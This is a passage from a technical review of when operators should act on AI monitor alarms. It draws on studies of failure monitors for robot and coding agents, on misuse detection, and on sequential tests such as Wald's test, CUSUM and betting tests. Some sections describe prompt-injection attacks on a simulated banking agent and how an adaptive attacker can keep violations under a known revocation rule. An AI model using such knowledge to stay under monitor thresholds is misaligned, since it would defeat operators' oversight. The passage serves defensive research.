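With OpenVLA-OFT, two in three alarms were correct, but acting on them was still worse than ignoring them all. The average alarm came at step 133 of 220, so a correct stop saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A mistaken stop lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. The researchers had tuned the monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would have been too high even if the monitor had achieved that rate.

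Standard measures of accuracy and timing did not show whether acting on a monitor's alarms was worthwhile. Across several monitors and test sets, the monitor did better on those measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on its alarms clearly reduced losses compared with never intervening in none of 15. When the team instead chose thresholds to minimise losses, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new data.

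The result depends on the workload, since one monitor did save a little when the policy was deliberately weakened and failed 34% of the time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also assumed the costs instead of measuring them, although the result for OpenVLA-OFT held when they varied the value assigned to time tenfold. All the failures were timeouts in a simulator, so a missed failure only wasted time. If a robot were about to break something, L would be much larger and the threshold much lower.

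### The same alarm with different interventions

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, also from October 2026, give a formula for coding agents that a monitor can restart from scratch. Let q be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and r the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor flags a share t of the attempts that would fail and a share f of those that would succeed. The change in the success rate is

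gain = (1 − q) × t × r − q × f × (1 − r)

The first term counts failing attempts that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successful attempts that it turns into failures. For example, a monitor that is right 90% of the time on an even mix of failing and successful attempts has q = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Restarting on this monitor's alarms lowers the success rate by 5 points if a fresh attempt never succeeds, but raises it by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

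If a restart succeeds with probability r, restarting a doomed attempt gains r on average and restarting a good one loses 1 − r, so the operator should restart when the chance of failure reaches 1 − r. An operator whose restarts work 80% of the time should act on a 20% chance of failure, while one whose restarts work 10% of the time should wait until the chance is 90%.

Jain and Vedam's experiments tested a fixed cutoff instead of a monitor. Two models had 30 calls to fix each of seven problems in SymPy, a mathematics library. Restarting after 16 calls without success raised the first model's estimated success rate by 2.29 points and lowered the second's by 42.29, because the second model often finished after call 16. The first model's gain came entirely from one failed attempt on one problem, and it disappeared when Jain and Vedam added 12 more problems.

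They then checked 103 situations in which an attempt was still running, and could not establish in any of them whether restarting or continuing was better. They had only five attempts per problem and model, and they used a cautious statistical method that requires 42 failures in a row, for a single comparison, to show that an action succeeds less than 10% of the time. Operators who want to know whether their interventions work may need a lot of data.

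A risk estimate can be accurate without helping an operator choose a response. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked at agents in ALFWorld with a predicted failure risk above 0.7. The best action was to hand the task to an expert in 46% of cases, and to give up in another 48% because nobody could still save the run. The two kinds of case had similar scores, so moving the threshold couldn't separate them. Calibrating a confidence score almost perfectly didn't help either, but training the monitor to predict how well the intervention would turn out did. In a test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained this way handed over fewer tasks (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%) than one that relied on failure scores. The benefit was small on two reasoning benchmarks.

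*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), the third of the October 2026 studies, allowed a supervisor one intervention per run. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds, cancelling orders and adjusting stock. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far, without knowing whether it would fail, and could let the action proceed or replace it with another. The researchers then continued the run five times from the replacement action and five times from the agent's original action, and compared the results to account for successes the agent would have achieved anyway.

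They tested five supervisors on 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure. Two of them had exactly the same detection record and very different effects:

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Successful runs with an intervention | Gain in success on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
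| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

GPT-6.1 Sol tended to use its only intervention early, to make the agent read a document or an order. The agent could then repeat its mistake when it made the later decision, and GPT-6.1 Sol could no longer step in. When the researchers showed the same model the complete runs and told it that they had failed, it improved by 45.2 points.

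False alarms did almost no damage here, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. Canale and Soulis subtracted 5 points for each interruption. With that penalty, an intervention by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is worthwhile if the run has more than about an 11% chance of failing, compared with 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures come from one simulated business, and the researchers selected runs that failed or succeeded consistently, so real interventions may have smaller effects.

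### From task failure to misuse

The formulas also apply to misuse, but the numbers from these studies don't. Without any intervention, the two robot policies in the RESCUE table failed in 11% to 14% of attempts, and the agent that gained 2.8 points in ALFWorld failed in about 94%, whereas the running example has one misuse session in 10,000. People who misuse AI may also hide what they are doing or open a second account when stopped, which a failing robot doesn't do. The balance of benefit and harm can also be reversed. In the robot study, a correct stop saved a few seconds and a mistaken one forced a full reset, whereas ending a chat may inconvenience a legitimate user very little and spare a victim a great deal of harm.

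The need to measure the intervention's effect as well as the alarm's accuracy does carry over. A flag that arrives after a phishing agent has mailed the stolen data to the attacker is very likely to be right, but ending the session then comes too late to prevent the harm. The operator might still want to suspend the account to prevent the next attack, which is a separate decision with its own L.

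Measuring L is harder for misuse, since no operator can let a phishing campaign run to completion to find out what an intervention would have saved. An operator can estimate parts of L, for example by tracking how often suspended users come back with the same request. It also needs a comparison like the one in Canale and Soulis's study, because some misusers would have given up anyway. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly recommends judging an alarm about a coding agent by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions over equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise, a retry can look effective simply because the agent had another chance.

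### Unknown and catastrophic costs

The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of L, and nobody has a good estimate for the worst kinds of misuse. Suppose that one misuse session in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe that does 2 billion units of harm. That adds 20,000 to the average harm and lowers the action threshold from 9.1% to about 0.5%, so a single flag is enough to end a session. At the example's base rate, such a catastrophe would occur once in a billion sessions, so the operator could run the service for years without learning whether its guess was right. Yet that guess determines whether about 10,000 legitimate users in every million sessions are cut off.

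Larger guesses for L make the monitor irrelevant. In one of the setups that Pramod and colleagues tested, 63% of benign transcripts received the highest possible suspicion score, so a top score had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6. Such a weak signal would still justify ending a session if L were above about 630,000. If L were above about 1 million, the operator should end a session before seeing any signal, and above 9.9 million it should end even sessions that the example's monitor has cleared. A critic can fairly say that such a rule lets an operator justify whatever it already wanted to do.

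An operator cannot avoid the decision by refusing to pick a number, because leaving the session open is also a choice, and it implies that L is below some level. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), the correct answer when one of the two error costs is missing is to report a probability and make no decision. That is sensible for a model advising someone else, but it isn't an option for the operator.

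However, the operator can work out that level. In the example, ending a session after one flag makes sense only if the average misuse session is more than 111 times as harmful as wrongly ending a legitimate one. After two independent flags, the figure is 1.2. People who can't put a value on L may still be able to agree on whether it is above or below 111, especially if they consider each kind of misuse separately. L is probably below 111 for spam and almost certainly above it for serious help with a biological weapon.

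*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) applies this approach to three models that refused more often when a request had an image attached. Refusals rose by 5 to 18 percentage points on harmful requests and by 23 to 51 points on harmless ones. If 1% of requests were harmful, the extra refusals would be worthwhile only if one harmful answer were at least roughly 280 to 670 times as bad as one false refusal. At 0.1%, these figures would be ten times as high, and the study didn't measure how common harmful requests are. An operator using a break-even figure doesn't need an exact L but still has to know the base rate.

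Extreme potential harm is also a reason to look for better evidence before acting. Anderljung and Hazell argue that when the potential harm is very large, society should be willing to put more resources into designing a well-targeted intervention. In the running example, with L at 20,000, ending every session after one flag gives a net gain of about 800,000. Waiting for a second independent flag gives a net gain of about 1.6 million, because it still stops 81 of the 90 misusers and spares nearly all the legitimate users. Acting on one flag is better only when L is above about 110,000. This comparison assumes that the second monitor can respond before the harm happens.

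The people most able to cause a catastrophe are probably also the least likely to give up when a session ends. If so, intervening prevents a smaller share of the potential harm as that harm grows. Intervening could also cause rare disasters of its own. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could cause deaths in some industries. An operator that includes unlikely catastrophes in L but leaves them out of C will intervene too often.

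These replies don't provide a reliable value for L, and in some cases the critic's extreme conclusion is correct. If misuse of a capability is so harmful that the operator should end even unflagged sessions, the operator should not offer that capability to the general public. Anderljung and Hazell accept this for some systems, such as an app that generates fake nude pictures of real people. For a drug-discovery model that could also design poisons, they suggest a less drastic approach in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers, filters out highly toxic compounds, and lets researchers who need those results apply for them.

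## When is it better to wait for more evidence?

The 9.1% action threshold comes from comparing ending a session now with never ending it. Operators can usually also keep watching and decide after the next signal. Waiting may avoid cutting off a legitimate user, but it also gives someone misusing the system time to finish.

### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the general argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. An owner who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but an owner who builds can't turn the site back into wilderness. Arrow and Fisher showed that even an owner who doesn't mind risk should subtract an amount, called the option value, from the expected benefit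 of building now, because building gives up the chance to use later information.

Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). A planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average and then picks the best plan will choose irreversible projects too often. Averaging leaves out the cases where later news would have changed the planner's mind.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give an example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth −1,600 + 2,200 = $600 on average. But a firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price rises, and that plan is worth 0.5 × (−1,600 + 3,300) / 1.1 = $773. Waiting is therefore worth $173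 more, even though building now would be profitable on average.

An irreversible act is justified only if it is better than both waiting and doing nothing. This also applies to ending a session over suspected misuse. However, a firm that delays an investment by a year loses only that year's profit, whereas an operator that waits may let a misuser do something that nobody can undo. Both choices can have irreversible effects, so waiting isn't always better.

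### One more signal in the running example

Suppose that a misuse session has a 5% chance of completing its harm before the next signal arrives. The operator can wait, and then end the session only if the next signal is another flag. As before, the next signal flags 90% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use, with independent errors. If p is the current probability of misuse, the expected cost of waiting is

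p × 0.05 × L + p × 0.95 × 0.1 × L + (1 − p) × 0.01 × C

The terms are the harm done before the next signal, the harm from misuse that the next signal misses, and the cost of ending a legitimate session by mistake. With L at 1,000 and C at 100, the costs are:

| | After one flag (p = 0.89%) | After two flags (p = 44.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| End the session now | 0.991 × 100 = 99 | 0.552 × 100 = 55 |
| Never end it | 0.0089 × 1,000 = 8.9 | 0.448 × 1,000 = 448 |
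| Wait: harm before the next signal | 0.45 | 22.38 |
| Wait: harm after a missed signal | 0.85 | 42.52 |
| Wait: mistaken ending | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Wait: total | 2.3 | 65 |

After one flag, waiting is much better than either alternative. After two flags, waiting is worse than ending the session, because the chance of missing a real case of misuse now outweighs the chance of sparing a legitimate user.

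Waiting has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability of misuse, is between 0.12% and 40.6%. The option to wait therefore raises the threshold for ending a session from 9.1% to 40.6%. These two limits resemble Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds for when doctors should test a patient before deciding whether to treat.

The answer also depends on how quickly misuse causes harm. After two flags, waiting would be better if the chance of harm before the next signal were below 2.5%. If a pause added no loss of its own and reduced that chance to zero, the loss from waiting would be 45 instead of 65. After one flag, waiting is better than never acting as long as that chance is below 88%.

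However, the figure of 65 assumes that the next signal is the operator's last chance to act. If the operator can check again after a quiet signal, a miss can still be caught, so the 42.52 for missed misuse is replaced by 6.7 for everything that can go wrong at the later check. The total loss from waiting is then about 30, less than the 55 for ending the session now. With two more signals available, the operator should end the session at once only if p is above 60.6%. Calculations that look only one step ahead tend to understate the value of waiting.

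Waiting doesn't help if the next signal can't change the decision. With the partly overlapping monitors from earlier, a second flag raises the probability of misuse only from 0.89% to 1.7%. The operator wouldn't end the session at either figure, so it has no reason to wait for that flag. Likewise, if a session has a 60% chance of misuse and one more independent monitor doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to 13%, and the operator would still end the session.

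### Wald's test with two boundaries

Abraham Wald solved the general problem of when to stop collecting evidence during the Second World War, and published the solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of all the signals so far. Call the result the evidence. The operator ends the session if the evidence rises to an upper boundary A, clears it if the evidence falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise waits for another signal. If α is the false-alarm probability that the operator will tolerate and β the miss probability, the boundaries are approximately

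A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

For α = 0.1% and β = 5%, A is 950 and B is 0.05. In the running example, each flag multiplies the evidence by 90, and each quiet signal multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.101. Two flags give 8,100, which is above A, so the operator ends the session. Two quiet signals give 0.01, which is below B, so the operator stops checking. One of each gives 9.1, which is between B and A, so the operator keeps checking. Another flag would raise the evidence only to 818, so the operator would still need at least one more signal.

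This rule would end about 99% of misuse sessions and 0.011% of legitimate ones. Requiring flags on both of the first two signals, as in the previous section, would end 81% of misuse sessions and 0.01% of legitimate ones. Wald's test catches far more misuse because the operator keeps looking when the evidence is mixed. It needs an average of 2.4 signals for misuse sessions and 2.1 for legitimate ones. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer signals on average in either case. Their result holds if the signals are independent and the operator knows how likely each one is under misuse and under legitimate use.

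These figures leave out harm done during the test. If each misuser has a 5% chance of causing harm between signals, about 7% would do so before the test ended. An operator that knows L and C can choose the boundaries that minimise expected loss instead of fixing the error rates in advance. The 0.12% and 40.6% limits above come from a one-step version of that calculation.

Wald's test also assumes that a session is either misuse from the beginning or legitimate throughout. A user who behaves well for two messages can pass the test and then start misusing the AI.

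### When an account turns to misuse midway

Someone may steal an account that its owner has used honestly for years, or an agent may read a malicious web page halfway through a job. An operator that multiplies likelihood ratios from the first signal onward would be very slow to notice the change. After 500 quiet signals from the example's monitor, it would take 255 consecutive flags just to bring the evidence back to its starting point.

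Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many before it. Albert Shiryaev's solution, in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (1963), applies when the operator knows the chance r that a legitimate session turns to misuse between one signal and the next. The operator updates the odds that the change has already happened:

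new odds = (old odds + r) / (1 − r) × likelihood ratio of the new signal

One rule is to act when the probability of misuse reaches a fixed level. Shiryaev proved that a rule of this form best balances the chance of a false alarm against the average delay.

Suppose r, the chance that misuse begins between one signal and the next, is 1 in 10,000. During a long quiet period, the odds of misuse settle at about 1 to 89,000 instead of falling towards zero, because misuse could begin at any moment. One flag then raises the probability of misuse to 1.0%. If the next signal is also a flag, the probability rises to 48%. If it is quiet, the probability falls to 0.1%.

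Operators rarely know r. E. S. Page's earlier method, from *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), doesn't require it. The method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, because Page added up scores, but multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent:

new evidence = the larger of 1 and (old evidence × likelihood ratio of the new signal)

The operator raises an alarm when the evidence reaches a threshold. Because the evidence never falls below 1, a misuser can't build up credit through months of good behaviour. The operator chooses the threshold to balance false alarms against delay. For the example's monitor, three choices work out as follows:

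| Evidence threshold | What normally triggers an alarm | Average signals between false alarms | Average signals needed to detect misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One flag | 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | Two flags in a row | About 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | Three flags in a row | About 1,000,000 | 3.6 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer requires waiting for only about 1.2 more signals. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's delay generally grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. He also showed that when false alarms are very rare, no method can improve much on CUSUM's worst-case delay.

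Even a small extra delay can be too long. Prompt injection attacks in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark typically have a window of two messages, so a monitor that scored every message and needed 2.3 signals would often be too late. The decomposition attacks have a ten-message window, which leaves room for the higher thresholds.

In the running example, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the expected harm from mistaken endings by about 0.01 units per signal. But if there is a 5% chance of harm between signals, it also adds nearly 60 units of expected harm each time an account turns to misuse. The higher threshold is therefore better if accounts turn to misuse less often than about once in 6,000 signals. An operator will find that rate, like the base rate, hard to estimate.

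### False alarms over long sessions

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one check can be high for a whole session. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each step of an agent's work, and the errors are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

The running example's 1% false-alarm rate applies to a whole session. If it applied to each step, 99.3% of legitimate 500-step sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

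Errors within one session are probably not independent, because whatever triggered a false flag at step 40 is usually still in the transcript at step 41. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the share of legitimate 500-step sessions containing a false flag could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every step in an affected session is flagged, to 50%, if no session has more than one false flag. An operator can find the actual figure by running the monitor on complete legitimate sessions, rather than single messages, and counting how many contain a flag.

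The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% over 500 checks, the operator would allow each check a 0.002% chance. This works even when errors are dependent, but it makes each check much less sensitive. The operator also has to know in advance how many checks there will be, but nobody can be sure how long an open-ended agent session will last.

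### Tests that stay valid at every check

A newer family of tests lets the operator check the evidence after every signal and stop at any time, without fixing the number of checks in advance. These tests are easiest to understand as gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each signal, bets that the session is misuse, at odds that are fair if the session is legitimate. If the gambler becomes rich anyway, that is good evidence that the session isn't legitimate.

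In the running example, the gambler's money could be multiplied by 90 after a flag and by 0.101 after a quiet signal. If the session is legitimate, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 0.101 = 1, so on average the gambler neither gains nor loses money.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often a gambler can get rich this way. If the bets are fair or unfavourable under legitimate use, the chance that $1 ever grows to $1/α is at most α, however long the game continues. If a gambler who quits at $100 got there in more than 1% of games, the average payout would exceed $1, which is impossible when no bet has a positive expected return. An operator that acts only when the stake has grown a hundredfold will therefore wrongly end at most 1% of legitimate sessions, however many times it checks each one.

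The inequality holds even if the signals are dependent, but it requires that the chance of a false flag at each step be at most 1%, given everything that has happened so far. That is a strong condition, because a security researcher whose honest work looks like an attack may have a 50% chance of a flag at every step. The test would probably end that session quickly.

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm in any session that runs long enough, whereas an always-valid test limits the risk of one over the whole session. But an always-valid test can be slow to detect misuse that starts late. If it weights each signal heavily from the start, 500 quiet signals will leave its evidence score close to zero, and the score must recover from there once misuse begins. Weighting each signal less keeps the score from falling as far, but the score also grows more slowly if the session was misuse from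 the start.

### Learning rules for a betting test

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind to stop coding agents that are going to fail. Like most of the intervention studies in the previous section, it concerns task failure, not misuse. Chen and colleagues trained their monitor to produce the kind of signal that a betting test needs, whereas researchers often train a monitor first and add a statistical guarantee afterwards.

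The monitor is a set of readable rules. A language model proposed basic conditions, such as a tool error, a repeated action or an edit to a file. The team varied these to produce 5,356 conditions, counting their opposites, and used a search program to find combinations that were true at most of the steps in failing runs but at fewer of the steps in successful ones. The chosen monitor has seven rules and fires at any step where at least one is true. One rule, for example, requires at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps.

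The agent used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, on all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The researchers learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. The betting test could stop a run from step 50 onwards, once its evidence reached 100. The results on the test runs were:

| | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 29 of 98 | 0 |
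| Successful runs stopped | 3 of 22 | 0 |
| Tasks solved | 19 | 22 |
| Success rate among runs allowed to finish | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Tokens saved | 34.5% | 0 |

The operator saves about a third of its computing cost but loses 3 of 22 solutions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a solution is worth, which the study leaves to the user.

At the published settings, each step on which the monitor fires multiplies the evidence by about 1.07, and each quiet step multiplies it by about 0.77, which cancels roughly four firing steps. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the evidence can't reach 100 before step 73. Such small increases make sense here because the monitor also fires often in successful runs. In misuse cases, however, the harm may take only two messages, so this test would be too slow to be useful unless the operator had much stronger signals.

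One of the mistaken stops shows how a persistent signal can mislead. The agent had to change the default permissions on uploaded files in Django, a web framework. It made the change at step 19 and confirmed by step 28 that both kinds of upload behaved correctly, but then kept running tests that failed because of an unrelated configuration problem. The monitor fired at every step until the evidence passed 100 at step 73. The evidence curve was identical in a failing run on another Django task, where the agent kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file.

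The measured false-alarm rate was 13.6% (3 of 22 test runs), although the evidence threshold of 100 might suggest a rate of at most 1%. The method's guaranteed limit is higher than 1% because Chen and colleagues deliberately allowed 10% of the successful training runs to exceed the reference level for the bets, and because the limit must also allow for errors in learning from a small sample. With only 34 successful training runs, the simplified bound in the paper is more than 30%, even if the learned rules are perfectly stable. The test sample is also small, so the measured rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

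The test stopped 29.6% of failing runs and 13.6% of successful ones, so a stop multiplied the odds of failure by only about 2.2. This was enough to be useful when 82% of all runs failed, and 29 of the 32 stops were correct. At the running example's base rate, multiplying the odds by 2.2 would give a 0.02% chance of misuse.

### Permanent revocation and short runs

An operator can also use the betting approach to decide when to withdraw an agent's permission to work. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) describes a test that counts security violations as an agent completes tasks. The operator sets a reference rate of violations it considers normal. After each task, the test compares how well that rate and a range of higher rates explain the record so far. If the average likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, the operator stops the agent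 permanently.

By Ville's inequality, an agent whose chance of a violation never exceeds the reference rate has at most an α chance of losing its permission. Singh also proves that the number of violations above the reference rate can grow only roughly with the square root of the number of planned tasks, even if an attacker knows the rule and can see the current evidence. With α and the reference rate both at 5%, the limit is about 87 excess violations over 1,000 tasks.

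Over four tasks, the same formula allows an excess of 5.3 violations, which is more than the number of tasks, so it guarantees nothing. To see how the test performs in practice, Singh replayed 48 recorded runs of four tasks each, in which an attacker used prompt injection to try to make a simulated banking agent transfer money or change a password. The test raised no alarm in 23 of these runs, and it reduced the average number of violations from 2.00 to 1.56. It also raised no alarm in 36 of 50 recorded runs of eight tasks, in which a different attacker chose when to intervene.

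A single violation was never enough to trigger the test at these settings. Waiting for more is reasonable if a violation might be an ordinary accident and the operator can tolerate a few, but it is a poor rule if one transfer can empty an account. The test also uses perfect information about each outcome, because the software checks whether the transfer happened. A misuse monitor's flags are much less reliable, although they can arrive before the harm does.

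The test did better in live runs of 24 tasks against an attacker that knew the rule. It stopped 45 of 48 runs and cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run, with no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. The agent also completed only about half as many tasks, so part of the reduction came from stopping work. Singh notes that the operator has to count the value of the lost tasks. The operator also can't soften the rule by restoring the agent after each alarm, because every restart brings another α chance of a false alarm.

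### A simple threshold compared with sequential tests

An operator may not need a betting test. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared one with a much simpler rule, which raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using complete past sequences with known outcomes, and counted a safe sequence as a false alarm if its score fell below the threshold at any point, so the threshold already accounts for repeated checks. One version of the rule keeps the false-alarm rate within a limit on average, and a stricter version does so with high probability.

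The competing method was E-valuator, which other researchers had published in 2025. It estimates how much more probable the scores so far are for an unsafe sequence than for a safe one. One version acts when this ratio reaches 1/α, following Ville's inequality, and another learns a less cautious threshold from past data. All the monitors received the same scores. There were three tests:

- In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved problems step by step, and another model scored each step. Claude got 90% of the problems right and Mistral 26%.
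- FineHarm contains single exchanges with harmful or harmless answers. A small model trained for this task scored each answer as it unfolded.
- Anthropic's red-teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Llama Guard scored each turn.

The simple threshold raised its correct alarms earlier than E-valuator in all three tests. On mathematics, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, and E-valuator flagged them much later. The simple threshold caught the most unsafe sequences on FineHarm, but the second version of E-valuator caught the most on the red-teaming data.

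The delay figures leave out missed cases, as StepShield's Early Intervention Rate does, so a monitor that misses the difficult, late cases can appear faster than it is. The result still makes sense, because one very bad score is enough to cross a fixed threshold, whereas several good scores beforehand may delay a test that weighs the whole history.

Every monitor kept false alarms within the chosen limit except the version of E-valuator based on Ville's inequality, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The inequality holds for the true likelihood ratio, but E-valuator has to estimate that ratio from data.

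The monitors' performance depended heavily on the quality of the score. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on similar examples, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers. On the red-teaming data, they never caught more than 80%. Replacing the mathematics scorer with the answering model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation, reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%.

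Schirmer and colleagues also show that an operator can set the threshold to limit misses instead of false alarms. They say no earlier monitoring tool for language models could guarantee such a limit. False alarms then rise as much as needed to keep misses within the limit. That might be acceptable when the response is a brief pause, but when it is irreversible, the operator needs to limit false alarms.

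The limits in the experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, far above what a service with rare misuse could accept. The method can go lower if the operator has enough data. The formula for the average version requires at least 999 complete legitimate sessions for a 0.1% limit, and about 11,000 for the 0.009% limit needed for even odds in the running example. Those sessions must also resemble future ones. If customers start giving their agents jobs that last ten times as long, each legitimate session will have many more chances to cross the threshold, and the operator will have to recalibrate it.

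## What does search theory say about acting on an uncertain target?

The tests in the previous section apply to one session at a time. Sometimes an operator instead has good reason to think somebody is misusing the service but doesn't know who. For example, a bank might report a phishing campaign that came from an AI agent, and the operator's logs might narrow the source to a few accounts. Search theory is the mathematics of finding a hidden target with limited effort and imperfect information.

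### Koopman and searches without false detections

The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed much of the theory during the Second World War, when he helped the US Navy work out how ships and aircraft should look for submarines. He showed that a searcher who moves at random has a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of finding the target if the same effort could cover the area exactly once without overlap. Doubling the effort raises the chance to 86%.

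Later models divide the area into cells and give each one a probability of holding the target. Suppose a cell has a 50% chance of holding a wreck, and a search there would find the wreck 80% of the time if it were present. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the wreck is in that cell falls to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%, and the other cells become more likely to hold it. Searchers used calculations like this to find the submarine USS Scorpion and the flight recorders of Air France Flight 447.

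These models allow for misses, but they usually assume that a detection is correct. That is reasonable when searching for a wreck, because someone can send a camera down to check, but not in the running example, where fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. Zhang, Liang and Liu (2026) point out in *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception* that game-theoretic models of searches for moving targets typically ignore false alarms.

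### A race between tips and an attack

In *When is Information Sufficient for Action?*, Atkinson, Kress and Lange (2016) study a searcher who has to act on unreliable information. Their examples are the hunt for Osama bin Laden, a terrorist plot and a hostage rescue. In each case, a raid on the wrong place does damage and may warn the target, but waiting too long lets the target escape or attack.

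In the model, one target hides in one of n cells. The searcher can't inspect the cells but receives tips of the form "the target is in cell 4". Each tip names the right cell with probability q, and a wrong tip is equally likely to name any of the other cells. Tips arrive at random times, and the attack also becomes ready at a random time. After each tip, the searcher either engages (raids) a cell or waits. In the basic version, the searcher gets only one engagement. If it picks the wrong cell, the target realises that someone is hunting him and attacks at once with whatever he has ready.

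The searcher loses c from a wrong engagement, where c covers the damage to innocent people and any harm from the premature attack. The searcher loses d if an attack reaches maturity. Only the ratio of these losses matters, so we can set c to 1 and let a be the loss from a mature attack.

Timing also enters through a single ratio, ρ, which is the average rate of attacks divided by the average rate of tips. If ρ is 0.1, the average attack takes as long to prepare as ten tips take to arrive. The chance that the attack comes before the next tip is ρ / (1 + ρ), or 9.1% in that case. If p is the probability that the most suspicious cell holds the target, the two choices cost

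engage now: 1 − p

wait: ρ / (1 + ρ) × a + 1 / (1 + ρ) × (expected cost after the next tip, acting optimally from then on)

The searcher should take the option with the lower expected loss. The second line depends on its own future values, so the searcher must work out the best decision for every state that later tips could produce.

### Two cells and 70% reliable tips

With two cells, the searcher's best rule is to wait until either cell's probability of containing the target reaches a threshold, then engage. Wald's test has the same form. The decision depends only on the number of tips for one cell minus the number for the other, so five tips against three count the same as two against none.

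Suppose the cells start out equally likely and tips are right 70% of the time. Each tip multiplies the odds in favour of the cell it names by 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. A lead of one tip therefore gives a probability of 70%, two gives 84%, and three gives 93%. The table shows the expected loss from waiting at each lead when a wrong engagement and a mature attack are equally bad (a = 1).

| Lead required | Chance of engaging the right cell | Expected cost, ρ = 0.1 | Expected cost, ρ = 0.05 | Expected cost, ρ = 0.01 |
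|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 70% | **0.364** | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.380 | **0.282** | 0.183 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.462 | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.552 | 0.364 | **0.117** |
| 5 | 99% | 0.631 | 0.425 | 0.124 |

When ρ is 0.1, the searcher should act on the first tip, even though it will be wrong three times in ten. Acting then has an expected loss of 0.300. If the searcher waits, there is a 9.1% chance of an attack before the next tip. Otherwise, the next tip agrees with the first 58% of the time, which gives a lead of two and an expected loss of 0.155, and disagrees 42% of the time, which gives a tie and an expected loss of 0.364. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.091 + 0.909 × (0.58 × 0.155 + 0.42 × 0.364) = 0.312, slightly more than from acting now.

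When ρ is 0.01, the searcher should wait for a lead of four, which takes about nine tips on average. The tips are equally reliable in both cases, so the sensible level of certainty rises from 70% to 97% only because the attack is slower.

Misjudging ρ can leave a searcher worse off than picking a cell at random before any tip arrives. This happens when the searcher requires a lead of four but ρ is really 0.1, which gives an expected loss of 0.552.

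Atkinson and colleagues find that the threshold rises as tips become more reliable, because the next tip is then more worth waiting for. It falls as the attack becomes more harmful or more imminent. A better informant doesn't always lead the searcher to act after fewer tips, because each tip counts for more but the threshold is also higher. When tips arrive much faster than attacks, a modest improvement in a poor informant can lead the searcher to collect more tips before acting.

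If the attack is harmful enough, the searcher should raid one of the two cells at random without waiting for any information. With 70% reliable tips and ρ at 0.1, this happens once a mature attack is at least 2.5 times as bad as a wrong engagement. The equivalent for an AI service would be banning one of two accounts at random, which makes sense only if the operator is certain that one of them is guilty.

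### More than two cells

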